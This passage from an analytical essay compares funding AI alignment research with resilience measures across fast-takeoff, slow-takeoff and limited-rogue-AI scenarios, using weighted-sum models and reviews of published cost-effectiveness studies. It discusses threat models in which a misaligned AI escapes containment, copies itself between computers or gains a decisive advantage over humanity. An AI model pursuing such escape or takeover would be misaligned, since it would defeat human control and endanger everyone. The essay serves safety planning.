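A limited rogue AI is probably closer in ability to the systems researchers can test, so methods that work in the laboratory are more likely to work on it. But these methods can prevent a rogue AI only if its developer uses them. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that it focuses on a single developer's ability to make AI safe, when humanity's survival depends on everyone's. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of producing a rogue AI and one careless developer has a 50% chance. The chance of at least one rogue AI is about 54%. If a better method removes all the risk at the nine careful developers, the chance falls only to 50%. If the careless developer halves its own risk by adopting a method because it is cheaper, and nobody else changes anything, the chance falls to about 31%.

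Alignment research can therefore do a lot of good by making known methods easier to use. The August experiment is encouraging because the winning solution for Opus 4.8 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But developers may not use a method even when it is easy to apply. OpenAI, for example, did not use its own monitoring software in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Some people will remove safeguards deliberately. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to accept harmful requests, or to copy itself between computers, and then release it. Better alignment training by the original developer may make this harder but cannot rule it out. Resilience has an advantage in this band because secure networks and backup systems help whatever the reason for an attack. For alignment research, as for resilience, most of the reduction in existential risk here comes from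 the close contests.

In a fast takeoff, only the leading developer may need to adopt the right alignment methods, so there are fewer people to persuade. But if that developer doesn't use them, other developers' caution won't help. In a slow takeoff, many developers may have to keep using good methods for years, and some will be tempted to drop them to keep up with competitors.

### If alignment research is nearly hopeless too

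MIRI believes researchers are not on track to solve alignment before the leading companies build superintelligence. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, partly because too few experts can tell a workable proposal from a fatal one. It also thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. MIRI argues that a slow takeoff would not remove the problem, because many of the difficulties appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

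If this is right, both kinds of spending are worth almost nothing in a fast takeoff, so that scenario gives a funder little reason to choose one over the other. Resilience would also lose much of its value in a slow takeoff, because an extra ten years would not be enough for researchers to finish their work on alignment. The money would then be best spent on stopping companies from building superintelligence at all. MIRI has acted on this conclusion. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought in early 2024 that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

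Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up now on using AI labour for alignment. He thinks long global pauses would be hard to achieve, although he still considers restraint extremely important. In a one-line summary of a later essay on automating alignment research, he writes that "we have a real shot" but that there are many ways to fail. The August experiment supports his view for faults that people can measure. It does not settle the disagreement, because MIRI mainly worries about faults that tests on safe systems would not reveal.

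A funder who finds MIRI's argument persuasive should not set the value of alignment research to zero. If there is a 90% chance that no amount of research would succeed in time, the expected value of the research is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Pessimism changes how alignment research ranks against resilience only if it reduces the value of one by a larger proportion than the other. For example, the belief that alignment methods will not transfer to superhuman AI mainly lowers the value of alignment research, while the belief that a superintelligence could get around any defence mainly lowers the value of resilience.

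### The direction of each effect

"Up" means that an effect raises the value of an early dollar for alignment research in that band, and "down" means that the effect lowers that value.

| Effect | Fast takeoff to decisive advantage | Slow takeoff | Limited rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI would have caused an existential catastrophe | Up | Up | Down |
| Learning from earlier failures | Down | Up (disputed) | Up |
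| Transfer of methods from weaker systems | Down (disputed) | Down (disputed) | Up |
| AI labour | Little change (disputed) | Up (disputed) | Up |
| Research that others will fund later | Up, because there is little | Down | Down |
| Developers or users who bypass the methods | Down if the leader does so | Down | Down |

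## How scenario weights decide which spending ranks higher

Funders have to spend their money before they know whether takeoff will be fast or slow. They can estimate what each option adds in each scenario band, then average the results, weighting each band by its probability. They can use the same calculation to find how probable a fast takeoff must be before alignment research adds more than resilience.

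### The weighted sum

Suppose a misaligned AI will arise if nobody spends extra money. With three scenario bands,

*chance of avoiding existential catastrophe = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃.*

Each *w* is a scenario weight, and the three weights add up to 100%. Each *s* is humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe in the corresponding band. Alignment research raises *s* when it stops the dangerous AI from arising. Resilience raises *s* when it helps people survive an AI that would otherwise have defeated them.

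As long as spending leaves the weights alone, the marginal value of either option is

*w₁ × gain in band 1 + w₂ × gain in band 2 + w₃ × gain in band 3.*

Forethought compares early and late arrival dates for AI in a similar way. It considers both the probability of each scenario and its "leverage", the difference a strategy would make if that scenario occurred. An improbable scenario can therefore deserve most of a budget, leaving very little for a probable one, if spending would make enough of a difference there.

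These gains apply only to futures in which a misaligned AI would arise. If the chance of that is 10%, a gain of 0.05 percentage points in the sum lowers the overall risk by 0.005 percentage points. Multiplying by this chance shrinks both options' gains in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which ranks higher.

### An invented example

Suppose that the next $100 million would raise the chance of survival by these numbers of percentage points:

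| Spending | Fast takeoff to decisive advantage | Slow takeoff | Limited rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Alignment research | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Resilience's lead | −0.079 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Nobody has measured these values. They follow the earlier arguments that preparations fail against an overwhelming AI and help most in contests that either side could win. The 0.10 favors resilience because it assumes that limited rogue AIs often lead to such close contests.

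Suppose a funder gives the fast band a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each. Resilience is then worth 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.038 percentage points. The same calculation for alignment research gives 0.0525, so alignment research ranks higher. If the funder lowers the fast band to 20% and gives the others 40% each, resilience ranks higher, at 0.060 percentage points compared with 0.036 for alignment research.

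Somewhere between 20% and 50% the two are worth the same. To find this break-even weight, compare what each option gains where it is ahead:

*break-even weight = resilience's average lead outside the fast band ÷ (that lead + alignment's lead in the fast band).*

Resilience leads alignment research by an average of 0.05 outside the fast-takeoff band, and alignment research leads by 0.079 within it. The two rank equally when the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.079), or about 39%. For a funder who thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than that, alignment research is the better use of money.

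### What moves the break-even weight

| Change to the example | Break-even weight of the fast band |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Resilience is worth ten times as much in the fast band (0.01) | 42% |
| Alignment research is worth half as much in the fast band (0.04) | 56% |
| Three quarters of the remaining weight goes to slow takeoff | 28% |
| Three quarters of the remaining weight goes to limited rogue AI | 47% |

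The ranking hardly depends on the exact value of resilience in a fast takeoff, because that value would still be very small if it were ten times higher. The ranking depends much more on the value of alignment research in a fast takeoff. If that were also 0.001, resilience would rank higher at every fast-band weight below 100%.

Two funders could also both give a fast takeoff a 30% probability and still choose differently. One expects most of the remaining futures to be slow takeoffs, where the two options are nearly equal in value, and should fund alignment research. The other expects mostly limited rogue AIs and should fund resilience. Asking people only for the probability of a fast takeoff would miss this disagreement.

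There may be no break-even weight. If cheap AI labour made alignment research worth 0.16 in a slow takeoff, and the remaining weight were split equally, alignment research would be worth more than resilience on average outside the fast band as well as inside it. Changing the probability of a fast takeoff would then not change which spending ranks higher.

The example also assumes that survival is equally valuable in every band, which may not be true. Forethought estimates, in a research note it calls rough, that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by the end of 2027. This is mainly because a very early date makes it more likely that a handful of people end up controlling most of the world's resources. The estimate concerns dates rather than takeoff speed, but a fast takeoff could concentrate power in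 the same way. If survival is worth 40% more outside the fast band than inside it, the break-even weight rises from 39% to 47%.

### Counting other disasters

Resilience spending might also prevent existential catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI. If this adds 0.02 percentage points to its benefit in every band, resilience's average lead outside the fast band grows to 0.07 points, alignment's lead inside it shrinks to 0.059 points, and the break-even weight on the fast band rises to about 54%. A funder who gives the fast band 50% would now choose resilience, even though resilience is no better at stopping an AI than before.

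This figure should include only reductions in existential risk. A funder who also wants to count lives saved in ordinary disasters needs to measure all the benefits of both options in the same unit.

The size of this bonus relative to the table's entries depends on how likely a misaligned AI is. A food programme that lowers existential risk from other causes by 0.002 percentage points does so whether or not a misaligned AI arises. The table's entries assume that one does, so a funder converts them to overall risk by multiplying them by the probability of a misaligned AI. If that probability is 10%, the programme's 0.002 is equivalent to 0.02 in the table. At 1% it is equivalent to 0.2, enough for resilience to rank higher at any scenario weight. Someone who considers a misaligned AI very unlikely may therefore favour resilience without having any view about takeoff.

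### When spending changes the weights

So far the money has changed what happens within each band but not how probable the bands are. It might do both. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *x* the amount spent. The product rule of calculus gives

*dP/dx = Σ wᵢ(dsᵢ/dx) + Σ sᵢ(dwᵢ/dx),*

where Σ means adding up over the three bands. The part with *dsᵢ/dx* is the marginal value used so far, and the part with *dwᵢ/dx* is new. Since the weights must always add up to 100%, one band can gain weight only if another loses it. If the money moves some weight from the fast band to the slow one,

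*extra value = weight moved × (chance of survival in a slow takeoff − chance of survival in a fast one).*

Suppose $100 million for resilience shifts 0.1 percentage points of weight from fast takeoff to slow, so that one in every thousand futures with a misaligned AI has a slow takeoff instead of a fast one. If survival is 50 percentage points more likely in a slow takeoff, this shift adds 0.05 points to the value of the resilience spending. At a fast-band weight of 50%, that value rises from 0.038 to 0.088, well above the 0.0525 for alignment research. If the money shifts the same amount of weight whatever the starting weight, the break-even weight rises to about 78%.

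Resilience might slow a takeoff, because a government that expects to withstand a rival's lead has less reason to cut corners to avoid coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and proposes deterring conflict by making a country's AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

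*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives such a government an economic argument. Whoever builds advanced AI first also bears the cost of its accidents, and a competitor that arrives later but manages accidents slightly better can overtake. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year. Accidents cost the leader 98 a year and the follower 5% less, about 93. The leader keeps 2 a year and the follower almost 7, so a follower that starts ten years late catches up about four years after starting. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to hurry.

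The effect could also go the other way. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, suggests that pacing could mean policymakers set danger thresholds for particular research activities. If a company crossed one, incentives would steer computing power and staff towards making AI safer, making society more resilient or spreading existing AI more widely. The report notes that better resilience could raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary.

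A higher threshold is reasonable if the defences work against the AI that follows. But a government might permit faster research because its software is secure, even though the eventual danger is an AI that secure software cannot stop. If spending $100 million on resilience moved 0.1 points of weight from the slow band to the fast band, the spending would lose 0.05 points of value. It would make catastrophe slightly more likely if the fast band had a weight of 50%, while at 20% it would still help, but less than alignment research.

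A fair comparison adds the same extra term to the estimate for alignment research, which can also change the pace of AI development. Methods that make an AI reliable also make it more useful for building the next AI, and a developer with better safety tests may feel able to move faster. The developer may instead find a fault through those tests and decide to stop.

A related mistake is to count the same benefit twice. If hardening keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, a funder can count this as a higher chance of survival in the fast band or as a lower weight on that band, but not both.

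The extra term also shows how easily a small adjustment can change the ranking. At a fast-band weight of 50%, resilience trails alignment research by 0.0145 points, and moving 0.03 points of weight would close the gap. An analyst could easily justify such a small shift with a plausible story, and it would be almost impossible to measure. When a ranking depends on such a shift, the funder should ask to see the result without it.

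Some spending aims mainly to change the scenario weights. Many of Fist and colleagues' recommendations concern verification technology, which would let rival companies or countries check how others use their computing power. These tools could make an agreement to slow down possible, though they neither align an AI nor repair a power grid. In the example, with a fast-band weight of 50%, $100 million for verification would beat alignment research if it moved a little over 0.1 points of weight from fast to slow.

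### When credible weights straddle break-even

Suppose the break-even weight for the fast band is 39%, and a funder hears two credible estimates of that band's weight, 20% and 50%. If the funder trusts both equally, the average is 35%, at which resilience is worth 0.049 points and alignment research 0.044. The funder can still rank resilience higher despite the experts' disagreement, but only by a narrow margin.

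#### Paying for a better forecast

A forecast is worth buying only if it could change the decision. Suppose a study will move the funder's estimate from 35% to either 20% or 50%, with equal probability. Without the study, the funder pays for resilience and expects 0.049 points. With it, the funder can choose resilience at 20% and alignment research at 50%, for an average of 0.056. The funder could therefore justify spending up to about $13 million of the $100 million on the study. A study that would move the estimate only to 32% or 38% would be worth nothing for this choice, because resilience ranks higher at both.

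One way to find informative evidence is to ask people in advance which results would change their minds. In a small pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, how likely a rapid acceleration of AI progress would be under several hypothetical test results. A funder choosing between resilience and alignment research has little reason to pay for a test if its results would barely change anyone's estimate.

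AI companies already hold much of the relevant information. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish, among other things, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones and how often people review or correct the work they delegate to AI. Published figures would help every funder, so they could be worth far more than any single grant-maker would pay for them.

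Waiting for a forecast also has a drawback, because some spending has a deadline. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues estimated that by the end of the year, Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. That left the United States about four months to prepare. One project they recommend, Operation Patchlight, would use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source code over three years. At a steady pace, it would be 11% complete after four months. A funder could start urgent work like this immediately and decide later how to spend the rest of the money.

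#### Splitting the money

If every dollar in a field bought the same amount of safety, splitting a budget would never beat giving it all to the better option, at least for a funder who cares only about the expected result. But returns usually diminish. Suppose that each further $100 million in a field buys a fifth less than the previous $100 million. The best way to divide $500 million is then:

| Weight of the fast band | Resilience | Alignment research |
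|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400 million | $100 million |
| 35% | $300 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $300 million |

The weights now determine how the funder splits the money rather than which option gets all of it, so errors in the weights do less harm. If the funder uses a weight of 35% when the right weight is 50%, it gets about 5% less safety than the best split would provide. Putting everything into resilience would provide 35% less.

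A small funder does not need to divide its own money in these proportions. If other donors have put nearly all of the field's money into alignment research, the small funder can bring the overall split closer to the best one by giving everything to resilience.

Splitting a budget works badly when a programme achieves little until it is nearly complete. Blocking half of a strong attacker's routes is almost useless, as the ten-route example showed. Half the money for such a programme may buy much less than half its benefit, so a funder should fund it fully or not at all.

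#### Choosing what does tolerably under every view

A funder who doesn't trust any average of the experts' weights can instead limit the largest regret, meaning how much worse a choice could be than the best one available. In the original example, where returns do not diminish, paying only for resilience has a regret of 0.0145 points if the fast band's correct weight is 50%. Paying only for alignment research has a regret of 0.024 points if that weight is 20%. Spending about 63% on resilience and 37% on alignment research limits the regret to 0.009 points in both cases.

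This rule has a weakness because the most extreme opinions determine its result. If one more expert says 80%, the share for resilience that minimises the worst regret falls from 63% to 31%, even if the funder thinks that expert is almost certainly wrong. Someone still has to decide which opinions are credible enough to include, which requires some of the judgement about probabilities that the rule was supposed to avoid.

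Several recent policy proposals have a similar aim. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies and identifies steps that a government should not regret whichever strategy it adopts. RAND argues for making resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree about the speed of progress, the risks and the right response. It argues that a wait-and-see approach leaves society unprepared whoever is right.

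Resilience is clearly better than waiting, but whether it is better than alignment research depends on which disagreements one has in mind. Jackson recommends resilience as a hedge across four futures, ranging from occasional small accidents to a "firestorm" of damage, and argues that it becomes more important as AI risk grows. Even the firestorm does not cause human extinction. Within that range the conclusion is sensible, because people can still recover and a worse disaster gives them more to recover from. Beyond it, resilience loses value as the attacker becomes too strong to resist. None of Jackson's four futures is in the fast band, so a strategy can do well in all of them and still fail there.

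Fist and colleagues use a more detailed test, favouring measures that address serious and irreversible harms, do not slow the spread of existing AI, are cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear, do not penalise cautious companies and countries, and do not create a regulator that others could misuse. Their 23 recommendations include better cybersecurity and biosecurity, which pass this test easily because criminals and natural diseases are already problems.

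Their third criterion protects a government from spending too much on a danger that turns out to be small. A funder who fears a fast takeoff worries instead that the danger is real and the money went to defences that could not stop it. Spending that would cause little regret in the first case could still cause more in the second. The full set of recommendations is more robust than its resilience measures alone because it also covers transparency, verification and international cooperation, which might change how fast a takeoff happens.

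### Betting on scenarios that can still be won

A funder might argue that scenarios in which humanity is doomed anyway should not influence the budget, because money should go where it can make a difference. The weighted sum supports a version of this argument, in which the funder can ignore the fast band, even if it is probable, if neither option would change anything there, as MIRI's pessimism implies.

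A band is irrelevant to the choice only when both options do equally well in it. In the example, only resilience is nearly useless in the fast band. A funder who ignored the band because resilience does little there would compare averages of 0.075 for resilience and 0.025 for alignment research, and conclude that resilience is three times as good. At a fast-band weight of 50%, alignment research is better, because it still achieves something in those futures.

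Yudkowsky warned in 2022 against a broader form of this mistake. He argued that people facing terrible odds make a convenient assumption and plan as if it were true. They make another at each new obstacle, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly does not exist. Suppose a defence plan would add one percentage point to the chance of survival, but only if AI progress slows, people detect the AI early, governments cooperate and the power grid holds. If each condition independently has a 30% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 0.8%, and the plan's expected gain is about 0.008 points. That is far less than the gain from either option in the example at a fast-band weight of 50%.

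The correct sum avoids this because it multiplies by the probability of every assumption. It also shows how much pessimism about alignment research affects the ranking. If a funder is 90% sure that alignment research cannot succeed in a fast takeoff, its value in that band falls from 0.08 to 0.008, and the break-even weight rises to 88% if nothing else changes. This is a legitimate reason to concentrate on slower scenarios. But MIRI's reasons for pessimism also apply to a slow takeoff, so a funder who accepts them has to lower the value of alignment research there too.

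Yudkowsky proposed that people measure their efforts by the change in humanity's log odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. On this scale, going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of survival counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, which can keep people motivated when the chances look tiny. When applied to the overall chance of survival, the scale ranks options in the same order as percentage points do. Averaging log-odds changes calculated separately for each band would mislead a funder, because it would treat these two improvements as about equal even though the second raises the chance of survival by about 167 times as much.

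*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish's reply to Yudkowsky, accepts the warning but recommends a different attitude. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the few cards that might still win the game, and the player can play as if one of them will come. Ladish distinguishes between assuming something unlikely because it is comforting and working on something that has to go right in any successful plan. For example, if surviving a fast takeoff requires a reliable test for deception, developing that test is reasonable even though the rest of the plan may fail. The test's value still depends on how likely the rest of the plan is to succeed.

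Commenters object that card players know their outs (the cards that could still win them the game), whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One adds that if an out is just that the situation is less bad than it looks, sensible general moves usually beat staking everything on one card. This objection has some force for funders, because an AI that seemed certain to gain a decisive advantage might turn out to be weaker. Funders can allow for this by giving the fast band less weight, as with the uncertain attacker in the ten-routes example.

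## What the published cost-effectiveness models assume about takeoff

The weighted comparison used invented values because nobody has measured how much either kind of spending would achieve in each scenario band. Two papers come closest to providing real values. Both compare resilience with AI safety research in the same unit and publish their inputs. But neither treats a fast takeoff differently from a slow one, and nearly all the benefit they find for resilience comes from disasters such as solar storms and nuclear war.

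### Radios, hand tools and a plan for food

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers what would happen if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped with it. The cause could be an extreme solar storm, nuclear weapons exploded at high altitude, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic that kept too many people away from work.

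The programme being evaluated would help people live without electricity, which is cheaper than protecting the power supply. Protecting the world's grids just against solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost roughly $100 billion. About $5 million would buy ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 small receivers that could print out instructions. Some 80% of the world's population could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The instructions cover tasks such as making farm tools and hitching a car to a horse. The rest of the money would pay for testing them and for government plans to move people to places with food, water and shelter.

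Because the inputs are so uncertain, the paper uses a Monte Carlo model, which gives each input a range of values instead of a single number. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar would save, and repeats this 32,000 times.

The model has two sets of inputs. Denkenberger chose most of one set and took the rest from a poll at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The people polled had just heard a presentation on the subject. They chose from broad ranges, and an answer of "10% to 100%" counted as 30%. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's four authors, supplied the other set. The averages for a worldwide loss of industry are:

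| Input | Poll model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Useful life of the preparations | 25 years | 20 years |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the averages in each model gives a rough estimate of the programme's benefit. In Sandberg's model, the chance of a worldwide loss of industry over 20 years is about 1.8%. Such a loss would reduce humanity's potential by 7%, and the programme would prevent 3% of that reduction, so it preserves about 0.004% of humanity's potential. The same calculation for the poll model gives about 0.5%, more than a hundred times as much. The models differ most, by far, on how well the programme would work.

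Both models also include smaller disasters that stop a tenth of the world's industry. These account for much of the benefit in the poll model but very little in Sandberg's.

### The price of AI safety

The AI side of the comparison, which the papers call AGI safety, adapts earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, give the fullest account of how it works:

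- *The risk from AI.* One method takes the total existential risk over the next century, 16% on average, and attributes 26% of it to AI. Another estimates the risk from AI directly, at 8%. The model gives the two-step method twice as much weight, which makes the average about 5%.
- *The effect of more research.* Doubling all the safety work that people would otherwise do would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes on average. The range runs from 0.1% to 10%.
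- *The contribution of one person.* The model expects about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive. One more researcher achieves 1.4 times the average of the next 500, because returns diminish, and attracts enough others to make 2.3 additional researchers in total.
- *The cost.* Paying one researcher for a whole career costs $6 million.

With these averages, one more researcher lowers existential risk by about 0.001 percentage points.

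Both papers estimate what a dollar would achieve after others have spent $3 billion on AI safety. That total was a forecast, and the 2022 paper put actual spending at about $10 million a year. By contrast, preparation for a loss of industry had received less than $100,000, mostly in volunteer time. The papers therefore compare a nearly untouched field with one forecast to be well funded. This is a reasonable way to estimate marginal value, but it accounts for much of resilience's advantage.

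### How confidence and expected value can disagree

The 2021 paper reports its results as a ratio and a confidence. The ratio is the average value of a dollar spent on resilience divided by the average value of a dollar spent on AI safety, so anything above 1 favours resilience. The confidence is the probability that resilience is more cost-effective than AI safety, given the uncertainty in the inputs.

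| Money for resilience | Poll model: ratio | Poll model: confidence | Sandberg's model: ratio | Sandberg's model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| The programme's last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

In Sandberg's model, the programme as a whole has a 76% chance of being more cost-effective than AI safety research, but its average value per dollar is only a fifth as high. These figures can both be right. Suppose a dollar spent on resilience is worth 2 in every draw, while a dollar spent on AI safety is worth 1 in nine draws out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Resilience is then worth more in 90% of draws, but AI safety is worth 10.9 on average, more than five times as much, because of the one draw in which it is worth 100.

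Sandberg's model produces extreme results more often for AI safety than for resilience. The 95th percentile for AI safety is 600 times the 5th, compared with 80 times for resilience. In the poll model, the 95th percentile for resilience is 8,000 times the 5th, and a few very high values help push up the average.

Denkenberger and colleagues think the confidences are probably more robust than the ratios, since a few extreme draws can change a ratio a great deal. That is a good reason to distrust the exact ratios, but a funder who wants to reduce expected risk as much as possible still needs them, because the confidences don't reflect how much better one option is than the other.

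The ratios also show how much spending on resilience each model would justify. The paper assumes that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. In Sandberg's model, the ratio therefore falls from 20 at $100,000 to 1 at about $2 million. A funder who accepted his inputs and went by expected value would stop funding resilience at that point and give the other $48 million to AI safety. In the poll model, resilience remains more cost-effective than AI safety to the end of the programme.

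### Resilient foods and the reviewers' objections

The 2022 paper applies the same method to disasters that block sunlight, chiefly a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The programme would develop foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and sugar made from plant fibre, at a cost of roughly $100 million. One set of inputs comes partly from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Sandberg again supplied the other. The two estimates of the programme's effectiveness are much closer this time. The average survey estimate is that it would prevent 30% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war, and Sandberg's estimate is 20%.

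With the survey inputs, resilient foods are 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety for the next dollar and 6 times as cost-effective for the hundred-millionth. With Sandberg's inputs, the ratios are 100 and about 3 or 4. In the published abstract, the confidence that resilient foods are more cost-effective is 98% for the next dollar and 84% for the hundred-millionth with the survey inputs, and 99% and 93% with Sandberg's. According to the abstract, the difficulty of predicting humanity's distant future significantly reduces overall confidence in the result.

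The researchers sent the survey to 32 people and received eight replies, including two from the paper's authors. Four of the eight respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, which promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the answers in favour of such foods.

In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the paper, with overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 in its compiled ratings. The lowest came from Alex Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. His main objection is that the paper never compares resilient foods with doing nothing. Without that comparison, a mediocre programme could look excellent beside a very poor estimate for AI safety, and readers could not easily tell whether the programme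 was good or the AI safety estimate was poor.

Bates also thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent around 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. He doubted that early dollars are worth the most. If the money pays for inventing a food, it may achieve nothing until the invention is complete, in which case the first-dollar ratios would mean little. This resembles the ten-route example, in which half a programme gave almost no protection. He also criticised the paper for giving costs and benefits in the distant future the same weight as those today.

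Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) agreed in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* that the cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They defended the value of early dollars, arguing that the programme consists of separate research, planning and pilot projects, some of them cheap. They left discounting to future work, and said they had meant to attract more money to resilient foods, not to move it away from AI safety.

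In *Evaluation 2* of the same paper, Anca Hanea (2023) asked whether something outside the model might affect both the food disasters and AI. The authors agreed that it might. For example, a nuclear war could delay advanced AI by destroying chip factories, or AI in nuclear command systems could change the chance of war. The paper treats the two dangers as unconnected.

### Where takeoff drops out

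These papers give none of the six values that the weighted comparison needs. Their estimates for resilience belong with its benefit in other disasters, which the comparison adds separately.

That benefit could still determine the ranking. If the poll model is right, the first $30 million for radios and food plans is more cost-effective than AI safety research at the $3 billion margin, even without counting any benefit in a rogue-AI scenario. With Sandberg's inputs, this is true of only about the first $2 million. Neither result extends to hardening. The 2021 paper left grid protection out of its programme because of the cost, and the cost-effectiveness of shortwave radios is little evidence of whether $100 billion for power grids would be well spent.

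On the AI side, the model uses a single distribution for every kind of takeoff. The input for doubling safety research, which averages 3%, combines futures in which researchers can correct their mistakes with futures in which they get only one attempt. Someone who became convinced that takeoff would last two weeks could not use the model to decide whether to raise or lower the 3%.

The papers' robustness tests do not fill this gap. Denkenberger and colleagues set one resilience input after another to a pessimistic value until AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. In the 2021 paper, this took seven inputs in the poll model and four in Sandberg's. They did not test the AI inputs, because they had adapted them from earlier work that already discussed their uncertainties. So they never varied the effect of doubling research, even though its range covers a factor of a hundred. The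 conclusion holds under quite pessimistic assumptions about resilience, but it is unknown how optimistic the assumptions about AI safety could be before it failed.

The 2021 paper mentions one direct connection with rogue AI, which is that people might shut off the world's electricity to stop it. But the paper gives this possibility no probability of its own and assigns no value to being able to do it. This omission probably understates the value of resilience against an AI that a shutdown could stop, because preparations such as radios and food plans could make the shutdown survivable. The effect could be large. A 0.1% chance each year that governments would shut down the world's power for this reason would make a worldwide loss of industry about twice as likely as Sandberg assumes.

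### If AI arrives in five years

AI could change the models' results for resilience by shortening the useful life of the preparations, which is one of the inputs. The 2022 paper notes that resilient foods would stop being useful once AGI arrived, because AGI would either destroy humanity or provide much better technology for surviving a disaster. The same reasoning applies to radios and hand tools, but Sandberg's 20-year average in the 2021 paper comes from a cautious estimate of how long communications equipment lasts and does not take AI into account.

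Suppose instead that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives in five years and makes the preparations irrelevant. In the model, the benefit is the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of years the preparations would help, so cutting those years from 20 to 5 divides the benefit by four. In Sandberg's model, the ratio for the next dollar falls from 20 to 5, and the programme's average falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The point at which AI safety becomes the better purchase falls from about $2 million to about $500,000. Five years is within the range Sandberg used, at the low end.

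This effect comes from AI's arrival date, not takeoff speed. The calculation uses only the date when the preparations stop being useful, so it gives the same answer for a fast takeoff and a slow one. In practice, a slow takeoff would probably make that date later, because people would still need protection from solar storms while AI gradually improved. The calculation also simplifies by leaving the value of AI safety research unchanged. A researcher hired today would have only five years to work before AI arrived, rather than a whole career, but would also cost less.

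If AI arrives early, the case for resilience as insurance against other disasters is therefore weaker, even if the case for resilience against AI is unchanged. A funder who expects AI soon should correct the published ratios for this before relying on them.

### A fault tree with two kinds of takeoff

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, do separate a fast takeoff from a slow one. They use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

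- Superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can improve itself.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The third condition includes takeoff, which is either hard (too quick for people to intervene) or soft. More hardware, faster hardware or better software can cause either kind.

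The tree connects these branches to actions people could take. For instance, enhancing human abilities, perhaps by linking brains to computers, might help people keep up with an AI in a soft takeoff, so this option is connected only to the soft branches. Training an AI towards better goals while it improves also requires a soft takeoff. Barrett and Baum add that an early self-improving AI might take off more slowly because its hardware would be worse, though people would have had less time to make it safe.

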